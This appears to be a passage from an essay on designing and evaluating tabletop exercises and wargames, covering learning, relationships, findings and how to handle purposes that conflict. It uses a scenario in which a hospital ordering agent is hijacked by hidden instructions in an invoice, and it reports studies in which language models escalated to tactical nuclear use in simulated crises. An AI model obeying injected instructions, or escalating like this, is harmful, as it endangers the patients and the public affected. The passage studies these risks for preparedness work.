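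Panda and Reddie similarly argue that games between models provide data about models, and that it is a category error to use them to study how people would handle a nuclear crisis. League and Dawson accept that such games reveal more about models than about people, but they expect teams of people and AI systems to make future decisions, which would make the models' behaviour part of the subject. That is a good reason to study the model a government will consult, but not to use it as a substitute for the minister.

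### Where the escalation comes from

Even a claim about models can be hard to establish, because their behaviour can change with the scenario. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set leading models against each other in simulated nuclear crises. Panda and Reddie report that one side or the other used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. League and Dawson expected something similar when they simulated a crisis between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, but the models made non-operational nuclear demonstrations and avoided war. League and Dawson then gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war. The models used nuclear weapons only when Red also had an explicit objective to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

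There are at least three explanations for escalation by AI players, and each needs a different test.

| Possible source | Who proposes it | A test |
|---|---|---|
| The models themselves | Payne, as League and Dawson read him | The same game with models from several developers |
| Training text with much about threats and little about ending wars | Panda and Reddie | Similar models trained on different texts |
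| The game, especially the goals it sets | League and Dawson | One model and one scenario, with different rules |

League and Dawson ran each of their three cases only a few times and admit that they can't tell which explanation is right. Their game, unlike Payne's, also let players write any move they liked and initially set their own goals. They propose a few hundred runs of one fixed model in one scenario, covering all four combinations of free or menu-based moves and self-chosen or assigned goals. If nuclear use rises with assigned goals under both kinds of moves, the goals are responsible. This experiment would not separate the first two explanations, because a single model has only one training history.

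The prompt is also difficult to separate from the game. Snow Globe's prompt gave the more warlike leaders the goal of uniting or defending their country even if it meant war. That instruction also set the player's objective, much like a winning condition on a briefing sheet. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions.

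### What a thousand runs can fix

Running the same prompt many times deals with random variation. If 700 of 1,000 runs end in armed conflict, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, far narrower than four human groups could provide. But in Hogan and Brennen's test, changing the personas raised the rate from 5 to 70 per cent, and no number of runs with one set of personas would reveal that effect. League and Dawson compare this to a butcher resting a thumb on the scale, where weighing the steak a hundred times gives a precise but wrong answer.

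Using several models helps less than the number of runs suggests. The design effect, which corrected for players in the same room agreeing with each other, applies here too. With five models, 200 runs each and a correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same model, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.3, or about 61. The thousand runs are then equivalent to about 16 independent ones, and even a million runs of the same five models would be equivalent to no more than 17. The 0.3 is again an assumption, and the formula overstates the number of independent runs because it assumes the five models are a random sample of the decision-makers in question. If all five differ from ministers in the same direction, the calculation won't reveal that bias.

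Easy repetition therefore solves the problem of few runs for questions about a particular model in a particular set-up. For questions about people, researchers must instead establish whether the models behave like the people they represent. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that even a model able to mirror human decisions would capture how weird people are. League and Dawson suggest checking models against historical cases, mathematically optimal strategies and human play, but concede that none of these fully settles the matter. No two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war, so the most important comparison is missing. The hospital case is easier to check, since managers have had to switch off faulty software before and researchers could compare the models' choices with theirs.

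Comparing models with human players also brings back the conflict between teaching and research. To test whether model officials resemble real ones, researchers have to put real officials through the same scenario, with the same information and no coaching. The afternoon the ministry had freed for teaching would again have to go to research, at least until the comparison was done.

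## Measuring learning, relationships and findings separately

Organisers often judge whether an exercise was worth holding by a form that participants fill in before they leave. The hospital exercise could score 4.6 out of 5 even if the pharmacist enjoyed meeting everyone but learned nothing she can use. The head of security may have given it a high score out of relief that nobody asked how long a remote shutdown takes. The research institute's main finding may also be wrong without any participant knowing.

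Evaluators of training often use the Kirkpatrick model, which has four levels: reaction, learning, behaviour and results. Reaction is whether the pharmacist liked the session, and learning is whether she now knows how to disconnect the agent. Behaviour is whether she disconnects it when orders vanish, and results are whether fewer patients go without insulin. A satisfaction form covers only reaction. None of the four levels covers whether a finding is true, because the model is for evaluating training.

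Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, reviewed 15 studies and concluded that an exercise's main aim should determine how it is evaluated. Most of the exercises had several aims. An organiser who wants learning, relationships and findings needs a separate set of measurements for each, all starting before the exercise begins.

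| Product | Before play | Soon afterwards | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Participants answer questions about hidden instructions and emergency orders | They answer new questions on the same topics and handle an unfamiliar incident | They take a further test, as do similar people who did not attend |
| Relationships | Participants list whom they would call and whom they have called lately | They make the first list again | The organiser counts real contacts and checks who called whom in any real incident |
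| Findings | Researchers write down the question and what would count as a yes | Two analysts sort the notes without consulting each other | Another team repeats the exercise under different assumptions, and researchers compare the results with real events |

### Tests of learning

A before-and-after test should use different questions each time. *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel*, a review of research on sorting casualties by urgency, warns that people may do better the second time just from practice. The organiser can write two versions of the test, give each to half the group before the simulation, and swap them afterwards.

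A written test shows what the pharmacist remembers, and a new scenario shows whether she can use it. If she practised with a malicious invoice, the new scenario might involve an agent that orders ten times too much of a blood thinner. Taking the agent offline and ordering by telephone would show that she can apply what she learned, while searching for an invoice would show that she had only memorised the first scenario.

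She may also forget. One study that Chambers and colleagues reviewed covered a smallpox outbreak exercise whose organisers surveyed participants again one and six months later.

A comparison group is the part organisers most often leave out. Suppose hospital staff who attend improve from 50 to 65 per cent, while staff who only read a two-page memo improve from 50 to 62. The exercise then raised scores by about 3 points more than the memo did, at a much higher price. With forty hospitals, the ministry could train twenty in spring, test staff at all forty in summer, and train the other twenty in autumn, so every hospital would still get the training.

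The groups also need a test at the start. *Game versus Lecture-Based Learning in Disaster Risk Education* compared 166 pupils who played a game with 166 who heard a lecture, and tested them again two months later. The game group averaged 39.6 per cent before the lesson, against 32.6 for the lecture group, so comparing only the final scores would have overstated the game's effect.

*Disaster Preparedness Training for Emergency Medicine Residents Using a Tabletop Exercise* (Sena, Forde and colleagues, 2021) shows that participants can rate an exercise highly without scoring much better on a test. It describes a two-hour session for 18 trainee emergency doctors in New Jersey. Average scores on knowledge questions went from 63 to 64 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Confidence in handling a mass-casualty incident rose from 2 to 4 out of 5, and everyone who answered the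 final survey called the tabletop exercise an effective teaching tool.

The study was small and had no comparison group. Twenty-two doctors answered the first survey, which went to everyone on the training programme, and only 13 answered the second. The surveys were anonymous, so nobody could match a doctor's answers across the two. The exercise concentrated on teamwork and process, so the doctors may have learned things the questions didn't cover, but the only evidence that they did is their own opinion.

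Nurses at small and medium-sized hospitals scored higher on knowledge after the programme described in *Effect of a Tabletop Program for Training Emerging Infectious Disease Responses*. *Effective Educational Programs for Disaster Preparedness and Management*, a rapid review, reports that lectures improved preparedness more when organisers combined them with tabletop exercises. These results are good evidence that people can learn from tabletop exercises, but much weaker evidence about which kind teaches best. Only 6 of the 15 studies in the review by Chambers and colleagues gave enough information to meet more than half of the quality criteria.

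There is less research on AI-related exercises. *AgentBnB* (2025) describes a cybersecurity tabletop in which language models support the player. In its trial, four graduate-level volunteers played alone for about an hour and then reported what they thought they had learned.

Nobody knows how long an AI exercise needs to be, either. One player who had tried both the AI Futures Project's exercise, which took more than six hours, and a different 90-minute AI game thought the short game had perhaps taught about as much. This is only one person's guess, and having played one game may change what a player gets from the other. But an organiser could run four short sessions in the time of one long one, so it would be worth assigning people to the two games at random and testing both groups a month later.

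### A real emergency eight weeks later

Few researchers can test an exercise against a real disaster, because the two rarely happen close together. In Manchester in 2017, two exercises took place shortly before a real attack. On 22 March, 108 people from the region's health services, mainly commanders, attended Exercise Elsa, a one-day tabletop exercise. A week later, Exercise Socrates simulated a bombing and gun attack in real time, with 187 simulated casualties whom the ambulance service had to distribute among hospitals. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena.

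Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response*, surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to the 2017 terrorist attacks, 79 of them in Manchester. The 36 who had taken part in an exercise rated their training higher than the other 50 did (3.61 versus 3.06). This was the only significant difference among 18 measures. The two groups rated their own performance almost equally (4.06 and 3.94), and about nine in ten people in each group said their role had been clear.

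This gap is unlikely to be due to luck, even though one of 18 comparisons may easily look significant by chance. A gap this large would arise by chance only about once in a thousand comparisons, so the chance of seeing at least one in 18 is still below 2 per cent.

Participants credited the live exercise, Socrates, much more often than the tabletop, Elsa. Of the 28 Socrates participants who answered the survey, 24 said the exercise had made a difference to their response, compared with 5 of 13 for Elsa. The groups are small and eight people attended both exercises, but sponsors of AI tabletops should take the result seriously. Many of the answers came from staff who treated patients, which they had practised only in Socrates.

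All these figures are self-reported, by people who chose to answer a survey that opened almost three months after the bombing. Skryabina and colleagues call their results "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response, but they are strong evidence only that staff believed this. The equal performance ratings don't show that the exercises failed, because people who had missed them worked beside people who had attended. One participant recalled colleagues saying they were glad to have someone there who knew what to do.

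Theatre records and ambulance logs could confirm or contradict some of the claims made in the 21 interviews. One responder said the exercise had prompted their decision to keep operating-theatre space free for head injuries. Hospital staff said Socrates had given them the confidence to use a new plan, under which ambulances could bring each hospital an agreed number of casualties without telephoning first.

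Hospital staff also saw only part of the response. The public inquiry into the attack later found serious failures by the emergency services at the arena, where fire crews arrived more than two hours after the explosion.

Even with these limits, the Manchester study is unusual. In a 2017 review of 86 studies, Skryabina found that participants commonly felt better prepared and understood their roles better. Only a few measured the effects in people's daily work or in a real emergency.

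### Counting calls

One of the Manchester responders arrived at work that night and saw people from Socrates. "We looked at each other and went, okay, we've done this," the responder told Skryabina and colleagues. Organisers hope for this benefit when they say an exercise builds relationships, and they can look for it without waiting for a disaster.

Twelve people in the hospital exercise form 66 pairs. Suppose 8 of those pairs were in touch during the six months before the exercise and 20 during the six months after. Some of the increase may have other causes, such as a real AI incident that led people to call each other. If a similar group that didn't attend went from 8 pairs to 15, the exercise probably accounts for about 5 of the 12 new contacts.

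A count of contacts gives the same weight to a lunch invitation as to a call that rescues an insulin order. So the organiser can also call the developer's emergency line on a Saturday night and time how long it takes to reach someone with the authority to switch off the agent. The health service already requires English hospitals to hold a similar communication exercise at least every six months. CISA could also count how many organisations have used its playbook to report an AI incident.

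After a real incident, call records are better evidence than memories. They show whether the ministry rang the head of security directly in the first hour or reached her through three other people.

### Checking whether a finding holds

None of these measures helps to decide whether "ministers hesitate to suspend the agent" is true. How much checking the claim needs depends on whether the report presents it as an observation, a pattern or a prediction, but someone should always check the notes first.

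Two analysts can appear to agree more than they do. Suppose each reads 100 remarks from the hospital exercise and marks 10 as signs of hesitation. They mark 4 of the same remarks, and each marks 6 that the other does not. They agree on 88 of the 100 remarks, but 84 of those are remarks that neither marked. If each had marked 10 remarks at random, they would still have agreed on about 82.

Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for chance agreement, divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible. Here it is (88 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82), or 0.33. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

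In the Manchester study, a second researcher coded 2 of the 21 interviews and agreed with the first on 88.3 to 99.6 per cent of the coding. Many exercise reports offer less of a check than this. But the second researcher used existing codes, so the figures show that two people could apply the same list, not whether the second would have drawn up a similar list.

The next check is to repeat the exercise with new players and a different organiser, then change the assumptions most likely to have produced the result. If the ministers who hesitated to suspend the agent had twenty minutes and no technical adviser, another group should get two hours and an adviser. If the second group suspends the agent without much debate, the first group hesitated because it lacked time or technical knowledge.

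Comparison with real events is the hardest test of a simulation's findings, and some wargamers object to it. *The Use and Abuse of War Games* (CDR Salamander, 2026) quotes an article by Charles Edward Gehrke, who argues that people have wrongly judged wargames as forecasts or as substitutes for proof. He says games teach players to recognise threats. That is a fair defence of a game whose organisers promise no more. But if a report predicts how ministers will behave, readers are entitled to compare the prediction with what ministers do in the next real outage, and they can do so only if the organiser wrote it precisely enough for events to contradict it.

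### Negative learning

Players can also come away convinced of false ideas, as Bartels warned about role-playing games. *Wargaming Needs AI. The Department of War Isn’t Ready*, by the American AI policy group ARI, calls this "negative learning" and links the risk to a lack of feedback, because the US defence department does no overall study of what its wargames achieve.

To save time, the designer of the hospital exercise might let players end the attack by switching off the agent at one hospital. The pharmacist may then go home certain that this would work, even though a real attacker could still reach the other thirty-nine hospitals.

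For *Assessment Strategies for Educational Wargames*, Kuehn (2021) interviewed experienced staff at a US military college, who said that winning can convince students there was one right answer. Students who lose may blame a flaw in the game and dismiss everything it could have taught them. They are sometimes right about the flaw, so an instructor has to know the game well enough to tell.

Teachers like vivid play because people remember it. Combe (2021), in *Educational Wargaming*, argues that stronger emotions help students absorb a lesson, though the data from Combe's own game were preliminary. If the theory is right, it should apply to false lessons too. A player who spent an afternoon saving patients remembers succeeding, and may feel competent even if the success depended on a generous facilitator. Among the New Jersey doctors, confidence rose while test scores stayed flat.

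An organiser can detect this by asking how sure participants are of each answer. If the pharmacist gets six out of ten questions right both times, but her average certainty rises from 60 to 90 per cent, the exercise has made her less likely to check when she is wrong.

The scoring should also separate ignorance from error. *"GenAI Defaults to Bias!" Gamify AI Literacy Through Reflections on Prompts* (2025) tested a party game about generative AI on ten groups of three. The researchers graded each player's understanding before and after the game as accurate (1), unclear (0) or flawed (−1). A player who goes from no idea to a wrong idea scores a loss, although she could sincerely say in a survey that she had learned something. Gains and losses need separate totals, because an average change of zero could mean that nobody changed or that half the players improved while half got worse.

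This method requires known correct answers, which some of the most important questions about AI don't have. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard. Their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimates and nobody lowered them, while 20 per cent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

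The event clearly persuaded newcomers, but the survey can't show whether their estimates became more accurate. Likewise, a change in players' beliefs about AI after a game doesn't show that those beliefs became more accurate. The Harvard result also gives organisers a reason to compare their games with a talk, which is usually cheaper.

### When the players are the ones under assessment

A sponsor may want to measure the players. In September 2026 US defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced a Joint Warfighter Evaluation for colonels and navy captains seeking promotion (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon adds new ‘warfighter’ evaluation for officers seeking first star*). The navy's pilot will use wargames, alongside officers' records and other existing criteria, to help judge their fitness for promotion (U.S. Naval War College, *Navy Introduces Joint Warfighter Evaluation Pilot for Future Flag Officers*).

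In November 2026 Thomas Nagle set out three standards for such a test in War on the Rocks, which PAXsims' *Simulation and gaming miscellany, 24 November 2026* (2026) quotes:

- It should be valid, meaning that it measures the judgment senior leaders need. A submarine officer should not do better just because the scenario involves submarines.
- It should be repeatable, so that the same performance earns the same grade no matter who grades it or how often.
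- It should be comparable, so that a grade from the navy's evaluation means the same as one from the army's.

Nagle finds little published evidence that wargames can meet these standards, while Hegseth's memo allowed 180 days to create a framework that meets them. Nagle also thinks officers would need years of practice with feedback, which would require AI assessors whose judgment people can trust.

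Repeatability is especially hard to achieve in an open game, because players never face quite the same situation twice. The staff Kuehn interviewed also had trouble grading individuals within teams, and could not be in every room at once. Post and Rosen (2024), in *Using Crisis Action Planning Exercises to Assess Program Learning Outcomes*, examined crisis exercises that the Naval War College used from 2022 to 2024 to assess its teaching programme. They concluded that the difficulties outweighed the advantages, and advised the college either to tailor the exercise more closely to assessment or to use it only for teaching. Grading officers for promotion is harder than assessing a programme, and more is at stake.

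Post and Rosen see advantages in using simulations for assessment. Assessors can watch how people organise themselves, share information and weigh options, which a written exam can't show. But players who know their careers depend on the result have reason to behave differently.

Suppose a familiar plan always scores 70, while an unusual plan is equally likely to score 100 or 50, for an average of 75. If the pass mark is 60, the familiar plan always passes and the unusual one fails half the time. An officer who is there to learn should try the unusual plan, but one who needs to pass to be promoted should choose the familiar plan. A researcher who later uses the game to find new ideas will see mostly familiar ones.

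Candidates are less candid for the same reason. They will expect to lose marks for saying "I don't know who has the authority to do this", though it may be the most useful sentence anyone says in a crisis exercise. Rubel supports more wargaming in officers' education but argues, in an article that PAXsims also quotes, that games should be for exploration and not for weeding out officers under pressure.

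### What happens to lessons after the report

Measuring a finding is of little use if nobody acts on it. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency publishes a standard procedure for doing both, the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP). Organisers first set objectives and link each one to a capability, such as warning the public. During the exercise, evaluators use guides that list the tasks involved, and afterwards they rate each capability on a scale from "performed without challenges" to "unable to be performed". The organisations concerned then meet to discuss the after-action report and agree on an improvement plan. Each corrective action in the plan has a deadline and an organisation responsible for it, and a later exercise tests whether it worked.

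In the hospital case, one action might be for the developer to staff its emergency line at weekends by 1 March, with the head of security responsible. The ministry could check by ringing the line on a Saturday in April. HSEEP can't force the developer to pay for the extra staff, but it makes a missed deadline visible.

In Manchester, some problems took only weeks to fix. A participant in the Socrates exercise told Skryabina and colleagues that hospital staff had fixed a few basic problems before the bombing, so they could concentrate that night on supplying blood. The people who found those problems could apparently fix them without waiting for a ministerial decision or funding.

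Over three days in October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Britain's Exercise Cygnus, which rehearsed the seventh week of a severe influenza pandemic. The exercise report warned that the country's plans and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic" and listed 22 lessons, including some on the limited capacity of social care. The government did not publish the report until October 2020.

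Officials acted on part of it by drafting emergency legislation that later formed the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020. But preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal took staff away from pandemic planning, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard that the government had completed work on only eight of the 22 lessons when the pandemic began.

The inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, concluded that the United Kingdom had been ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency, let alone the pandemic that came. It also criticised planners for concentrating on influenza and on coping with a pandemic's effects, and for thinking too little about stopping the spread. Cygnus had the same focus, since its scenario began when the virus was already everywhere, so completing all 22 lessons would still have left large gaps. Alice, a smaller exercise earlier in 2016, involved a coronavirus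 and raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing, but it influenced national planning much less.

Counting completed actions would have revealed the delay after Cygnus, but not that the exercise's scenario was too narrow. Finding that flaw required comparing the scenario with other possible pandemics.

The inquiry recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. It also recommended that governments publish a report within three months of any civil emergency exercise and an action plan within six, except where national security prevents it. Those deadlines would let outsiders see which lessons nobody had acted on. But officials taking part would also know that an embarrassing admission could become public within three months.

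## Designing an exercise when its purposes conflict

Publishing every report within three months, as the Covid inquiry recommended, would help readers but could make participants more guarded. No design removes such conflicts, but an organiser can decide in advance how to handle them. The main options are to rank the purposes, hold separate events for them, spread them over a series of events, or divide one event into a fixed core and a free part.

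### Ranking the purposes

Ranking the purposes suits a sponsor with one afternoon and little money, because it costs nothing and lets the facilitator resolve conflicts in seconds. Suppose that twenty minutes into the hospital exercise, an official asks what a hidden instruction is. The facilitator explains if learning ranks first, but promises an explanation later and lets the group carry on if the ministry mainly wants to know how unprepared officials behave.

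Organisations differ in which purpose they put first. The UK government's *The Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub and the Analysis-Led Wargaming Framework* describes an approach in which an analytical wargame is mainly meant to produce and collect data for later analysis. In *Utopia or Oblivion*, Gartenstein-Ross and Urban explain that people who study possible futures value the exercise itself above its results. In the 2021 game they describe, a fictional celebrity writes a romantic comedy set in a Soviet labour camp. They recommend such absurd touches because people learn best from stories that stir their emotions. A researcher would probably have cut this detail, because nobody could tell whether players were reacting to the politics or to the joke.

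Ranking the purposes may leave the lower one with nothing. If findings always take priority, officials may go home still not knowing what a hidden instruction is. The organiser can prevent this by guaranteeing each purpose a minimum, such as half an hour of explanation once the researchers have their data.

Ranking the purposes fails when participants come for the lowest-ranked one. A developer's head of security who comes to meet officials but spends the afternoon filling in forms may not come again.

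### Separate events

With a larger budget, the ministry could hold a training day for hospital staff and a separate study of how officials decide. Each would then have participants and a scenario suited to its purpose.

Compton's story of two wargames illustrates the advantage for research. People who attended the famous provider's big event told their agencies how much they had learned. The junior analyst's team played most of their games among themselves, so they could abandon a bad plan and start again without wasting a general's time.

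But separate events compete for the same money and people. In War on the Rocks, Bartels warns that designers, qualified players and senior leaders' attention are scarce, and that poorly coordinated events can produce contradictory results that feed disputes between offices.

The less visible event may also never take place. American planning doctrine calls for testing each course of action against both the enemy's most likely response and its most dangerous one. With three courses of action, that makes six wargames per plan. According to Appleget, Kline and Burks, who teach at the US Naval Postgraduate School, military commands run at most one, testing the commander's favourite option against the enemy's most likely response. A ministry that promises to hold its study after the training day could easily never hold the study.

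The Naval Postgraduate School separates the purposes differently, by having the learners design the exercise. Since 2009 its students have designed, run and analysed more than 70 wargames for 35 sponsors as part of their course. The health ministry could similarly have trainees help build and test the hospital scenario, while experienced officials play it. The trainees would need supervision, since NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* advises against using inexperienced people as facilitators or adjudicators.

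### The case for mixed events

Many organisers would object that senior people attend only mixed events. A deputy minister may avoid a training course because it implies that she needs training, and she has little reason to volunteer as a research subject. She would probably prefer an afternoon with her counterparts from other ministries and the developer's head of security. If the organiser insists on separate events, both may fill with junior staff, and the people who would make decisions in a crisis still won't have met.

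This is a good argument, and organisers who have spent months trying to get time in a deputy minister's diary have reason to believe it. The ministry could easily test it by inviting some officials to a mixed afternoon and similar officials to a one-hour study, then comparing how many accept.

A rehearsal can also partly solve the problem. NATO Allied Command Transformation recommends running a high-level game with subordinate staff before the senior leaders play, and notes that this may produce usable data. The deputy ministers' staff may know better than their bosses which forms a suspension requires and who has to sign them. But the staff can't show how deputy ministers behave under pressure. A mixed event may be the only source of evidence on that question, which is a reason to hold one but doesn't make the evidence any stronger.

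### A series of events

In a series of exercises, research should normally come before teaching, because officials who have been trained can no longer show how unprepared officials would act. The ministry might study four groups of officials in February and build a training day in April around the mistakes they made. In September, people who had attended neither event could test the revised playbook.

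A series also makes it easier to let play end naturally. In an essay attached to the CNA paper by Weuve and colleagues, Rubel suggests that organisations plan several games together, let some stop before meeting every objective, and start each new game where the last one ended. If the power cut works in the first hour, the facilitator can send everyone home early and leave diplomacy for the next game. Rubel accepts that each game will then achieve less, but argues that poor results are still poor when they arrive on schedule.

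The last event should be a practical test rather than another discussion. NATO Allied Command Transformation considers wargames most valuable early in a process and generally unsuitable as its final step. The ministry could switch off the agent at one hospital for an hour and have staff order by telephone.

A series takes longer than a single event. If the attack comes in March, hospital staff will face it without the April training. By September some officials will have changed jobs, and the developer may have replaced the agent, so a better result might reflect better software. A series also fails if February's players tell September's what to expect, or if the money runs out after the first event. The sponsor should therefore commit the whole budget at the start, and each event should produce something useful even if no others follow.

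### A fixed core and a free part

The fourth option fits into one afternoon. In the first hour, every group gets the same briefing and the same injects at the same times, works without hints, and ends by writing down a decision. The facilitator then announces that the core is over. In the free part, the facilitator can explain hidden instructions, let a group replay its worst decision, or bring in a lawyer to say who may suspend the agent.

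The facilitator has to behave differently in the two parts. NATO Allied Command Transformation's handbook tells facilitators not to influence a valid decision even if they "know" it is wrong. That is right for the core, but in the free part the facilitator should point out the mistake. The handbook also recommends a practice turn so that players understand the procedure. If the study is about unprepared officials, the practice turn should concern something unrelated, such as a burst water pipe.

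An hour is enough to study how officials begin their response, but not how they negotiate with a foreign government a week later. The design also fails if a facilitator gives one struggling group a small hint, or if the analysts later mix notes from the two parts. Using different coloured paper for each part is a simple precaution against mixing the notes.

A fixed core is usually the best choice for a sponsor who can get senior officials for only one afternoon. A sponsor with a year and a secure budget can learn more from a series of sessions, each of which can still have a fixed core.

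### Forty officials in one afternoon

Suppose forty officials accept the ministry's invitation. If they all play in one room, the exercise produces one run and 780 pairs of officials who could get to know each other. Splitting them into four groups of ten produces four runs but reduces the number of possible pairs to 180 (4 × 45).

The organiser could then hold a second round with new groups, each containing two or three people from every old group. The second round also has 180 pairs, but 32 of them have already met, so it adds 148. The table compares this with two other arrangements, assuming that each session lasts two hours and everyone speaks for the same amount of time.

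| Arrangement | Fresh, independent runs | Possible pairs | Speaking time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forty together | 1 | 780 | 3 minutes |
| Four groups of ten | 4 | 180 | 12 minutes |
| Four groups, then four reshuffled groups | 4 | 328 | 24 minutes |
| Four groups, then all forty together | 4 | 780 | 15 minutes |

Reshuffling the groups lets participants meet more people, but it doesn't add independent runs. Suppose one of the four first-round groups thinks of asking wholesalers to ignore the agent and repeat last month's insulin deliveries. After the reshuffle, at least two people in every group have heard the idea. If all four new groups adopt it, the organiser could truthfully report that five of eight groups chose this plan, even though only one of the four original groups thought of it independently.

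In the second round, the officials are also no longer seeing the scenario for the first time. They know a newspaper will get the story, so they draft a statement early. A new scenario would solve that problem, but people would still bring ideas and habits from their first group. The second round can usefully show whether a good idea survives criticism from people who didn't think of it, but it does not provide four more independent runs.

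If the ministry wants officials to be able to call each other in a crisis, reshuffling the groups may create more relationships than running four groups and then a session for all forty, even though it allows fewer possible pairs. The second arrangement is best on paper because it keeps the four runs and allows all 780 pairs. But few people get to know 39 others in two hours, especially when each person speaks for three minutes.

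Seating also affects how many new acquaintances people make. If the forty people come from four agencies and the organiser seats each agency together, the first round may produce none. If the organiser spreads each agency as evenly as possible, 148 of the 180 pairs will be of people from different agencies.

### Recording judgments before any teaching

Each official should spend ten minutes answering a few questions alone before the briefing on hidden instructions and any discussion of the case. Would you leave the agent running? Who has the authority to suspend it? How sure are you? The officials answer again after the core and once more after the teaching. Each uses a code number so that the organiser can match the answers without knowing whose they are.

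Suppose 24 of the 40 officials would leave the agent running at first, 20 after the group discussion and 10 after the teaching. Researchers can use the first figure as evidence of how unprepared officials would respond, and teachers can use the fall from 20 to 10 to judge their lesson. If the organiser had asked only at the end, researchers might have reported that three-quarters of officials would suspend a compromised agent, even though most of the group would have left it running at the start.

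Early answers also provide more statistical information, because the officials have not yet influenced each other. If answers from people in the same room have a correlation of 0.3, as assumed earlier, forty answers given after the discussion provide about as much information as eleven independent ones. Forty answers given beforehand may provide nearly as much as forty independent ones, although colleagues from one agency will often think alike before they arrive.

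The method has two weaknesses. The answers an official writes alone may differ from what she would do with a minister on the phone, so they complement play but can't replace it. Someone who has written down an answer may also feel bound to defend it, though keeping the sheets private should reduce that pressure.

### Planning what to capture

An analyst can include private answers as one source in a data collection and analysis plan, which NATO Allied Command Transformation considers essential for an analytic game. The analyst divides each objective into smaller ones, writes a question for each, and decides how to collect the answer.

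In the hospital exercise, the objective might be to find out what delays a suspension. One smaller objective is to learn whether officials know who has the authority, which the private sheets can show. Another is to time the decision, which requires every group to note the time on its decision form. A third is to understand the officials' reasons, which requires note-takers during play and questions afterwards.

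Decision forms are especially useful because they serve both purposes. Players need them to organise their thinking, and analysts get a record without interrupting play. The handbook also recommends a written survey at the end, since forceful speakers can dominate a discussion, and native speakers can do the same in international groups.

The handbook advises having at least one or two analysts for each team, so four groups of officials would need four to eight. Sponsors may not expect to need that many when they ask for more runs. The analysts should try out the plan during a rehearsal. If the rehearsal shows that the game won't produce the necessary data, the organiser should tell the sponsor before the event.

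The working group that Downes-Martin chaired considered a debriefing straight after play invalid as analysis, but Weuve and colleagues, who include Downes-Martin, list the lack of a proper debriefing as a failure. They cite his estimate that 90 per cent of a game's data is in the players' heads and is lost unless someone captures it immediately. These positions are compatible if analysts use the debriefing to collect players' reasons and draw conclusions later. For that purpose, asking "Why did you wait for the developer?" is better than asking "What did we learn today?"

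### The agreement before play

The organiser should put the main decisions in writing before inviting anyone. NATO Allied Command Transformation suggests that formal games have a signed memorandum committing both sides to the schedule and resources. An exercise with several purposes needs a broader agreement, such as this one for the hospital case.

| What to settle | Example |
|---|---|
| Main purpose | Findings come first during the core, and learning comes first afterwards |
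| Question | What delays officials with no briefing when they have to decide whether to suspend the agent? |
| Changes to the scenario | Only the exercise director may make them, and only after the core, except in an emergency; the director logs each change and the reason |
| Records | Decision forms and notes without names; no sound recording, and no notes during breaks |
| Ownership of data | The institute owns the forms and notes, the ministry receives totals, and only the official sees her own test score |
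| Publication | The ministry and the developer have thirty days to request the removal of details that would help an attacker; neither can block the report |
| Permitted claims | What the groups did and the reasons they gave; no predictions about ministers and no verdict on the developer's product |

The ministry, the institute and the developer should all sign the agreement. Participants should see its terms on records, data and publication before they agree to take part, because those terms affect how freely they can speak. The rule about test scores matters for the same reason, since training becomes an assessment if an official's employer can see her score.

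Publication is likely to be the hardest point to settle. The developer may refuse to take part without a veto over what is published, and its absence may make the exercise much less useful. The institute could grant the veto and disclose it in the report, so that readers know a company could have removed unwelcome findings. If the ministry also insists on a veto, it would be more honest to run the event as training and publish no findings.

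A determined minister can still change the scenario halfway through, despite a signed agreement. The director can point to the agreement, and if that fails, the log will record what changed. Bartels, in War on the Rocks, recommends also explaining such changes to the players, because players who don't understand why the rules have changed lose faith in the designers.

### Checking the design twice

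Weuve and colleagues divide a wargame into ten elements and list the ways each can fail. They define failure as not meeting the objectives, so designers of an exercise with two purposes have to go through the list once for each purpose. The table shows the results for five of the elements.

| Element | Possible failure | If the purpose is learning | If the purpose is findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | The outcome is fixed in advance | Acceptable if it illustrates the lesson and the teacher says so afterwards | Fatal, because the players' choices can't affect the answer |
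| Scenario | It ends before players' actions have results | Serious, because players never see what their decisions led to | Harmless if the question is only about the opening decision |
| Players | They don't know the subject | Expected, since they came to learn it | Depends on whether the question is about informed or unprepared officials |
| Rules | Play is boring or annoying | Serious, because bored players stop paying attention | Also serious, but adding points to make play exciting may change decisions |
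| Analysis | Umpires make rulings that nobody records | A nuisance for the teacher | Fatal if a ruling affected the result |

The organiser should look most closely at the rows where the two answers differ, since a feature that helps one purpose may ruin the other. If the ministry wants the agent's shutdown to cause a shortage in order to teach a lesson, it can put the shortage in the free part.

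The list also covers working relationships. If the real aim is to build a team, Weuve and colleagues want the organiser to state that as an objective and the analysis to reflect it. An evaluator can then ask whether the officials got to know each other, and nobody has to claim that the exercise tested a policy.

Reused material needs a separate check for outdated assumptions. Rubel's essay describes a computer model that treated American aircraft as only 25 per cent effective at night. Its programmers had written this rule before night-vision equipment arrived, and it stayed in the model through later updates until student commanders complained about their results. AI scenarios can go out of date much faster. A hospital scenario from two years ago might assume that the agent can't telephone suppliers by itself. That assumption may not matter in a lesson about whom to call, but it could ruin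 a study of whether telephone orders are safe.

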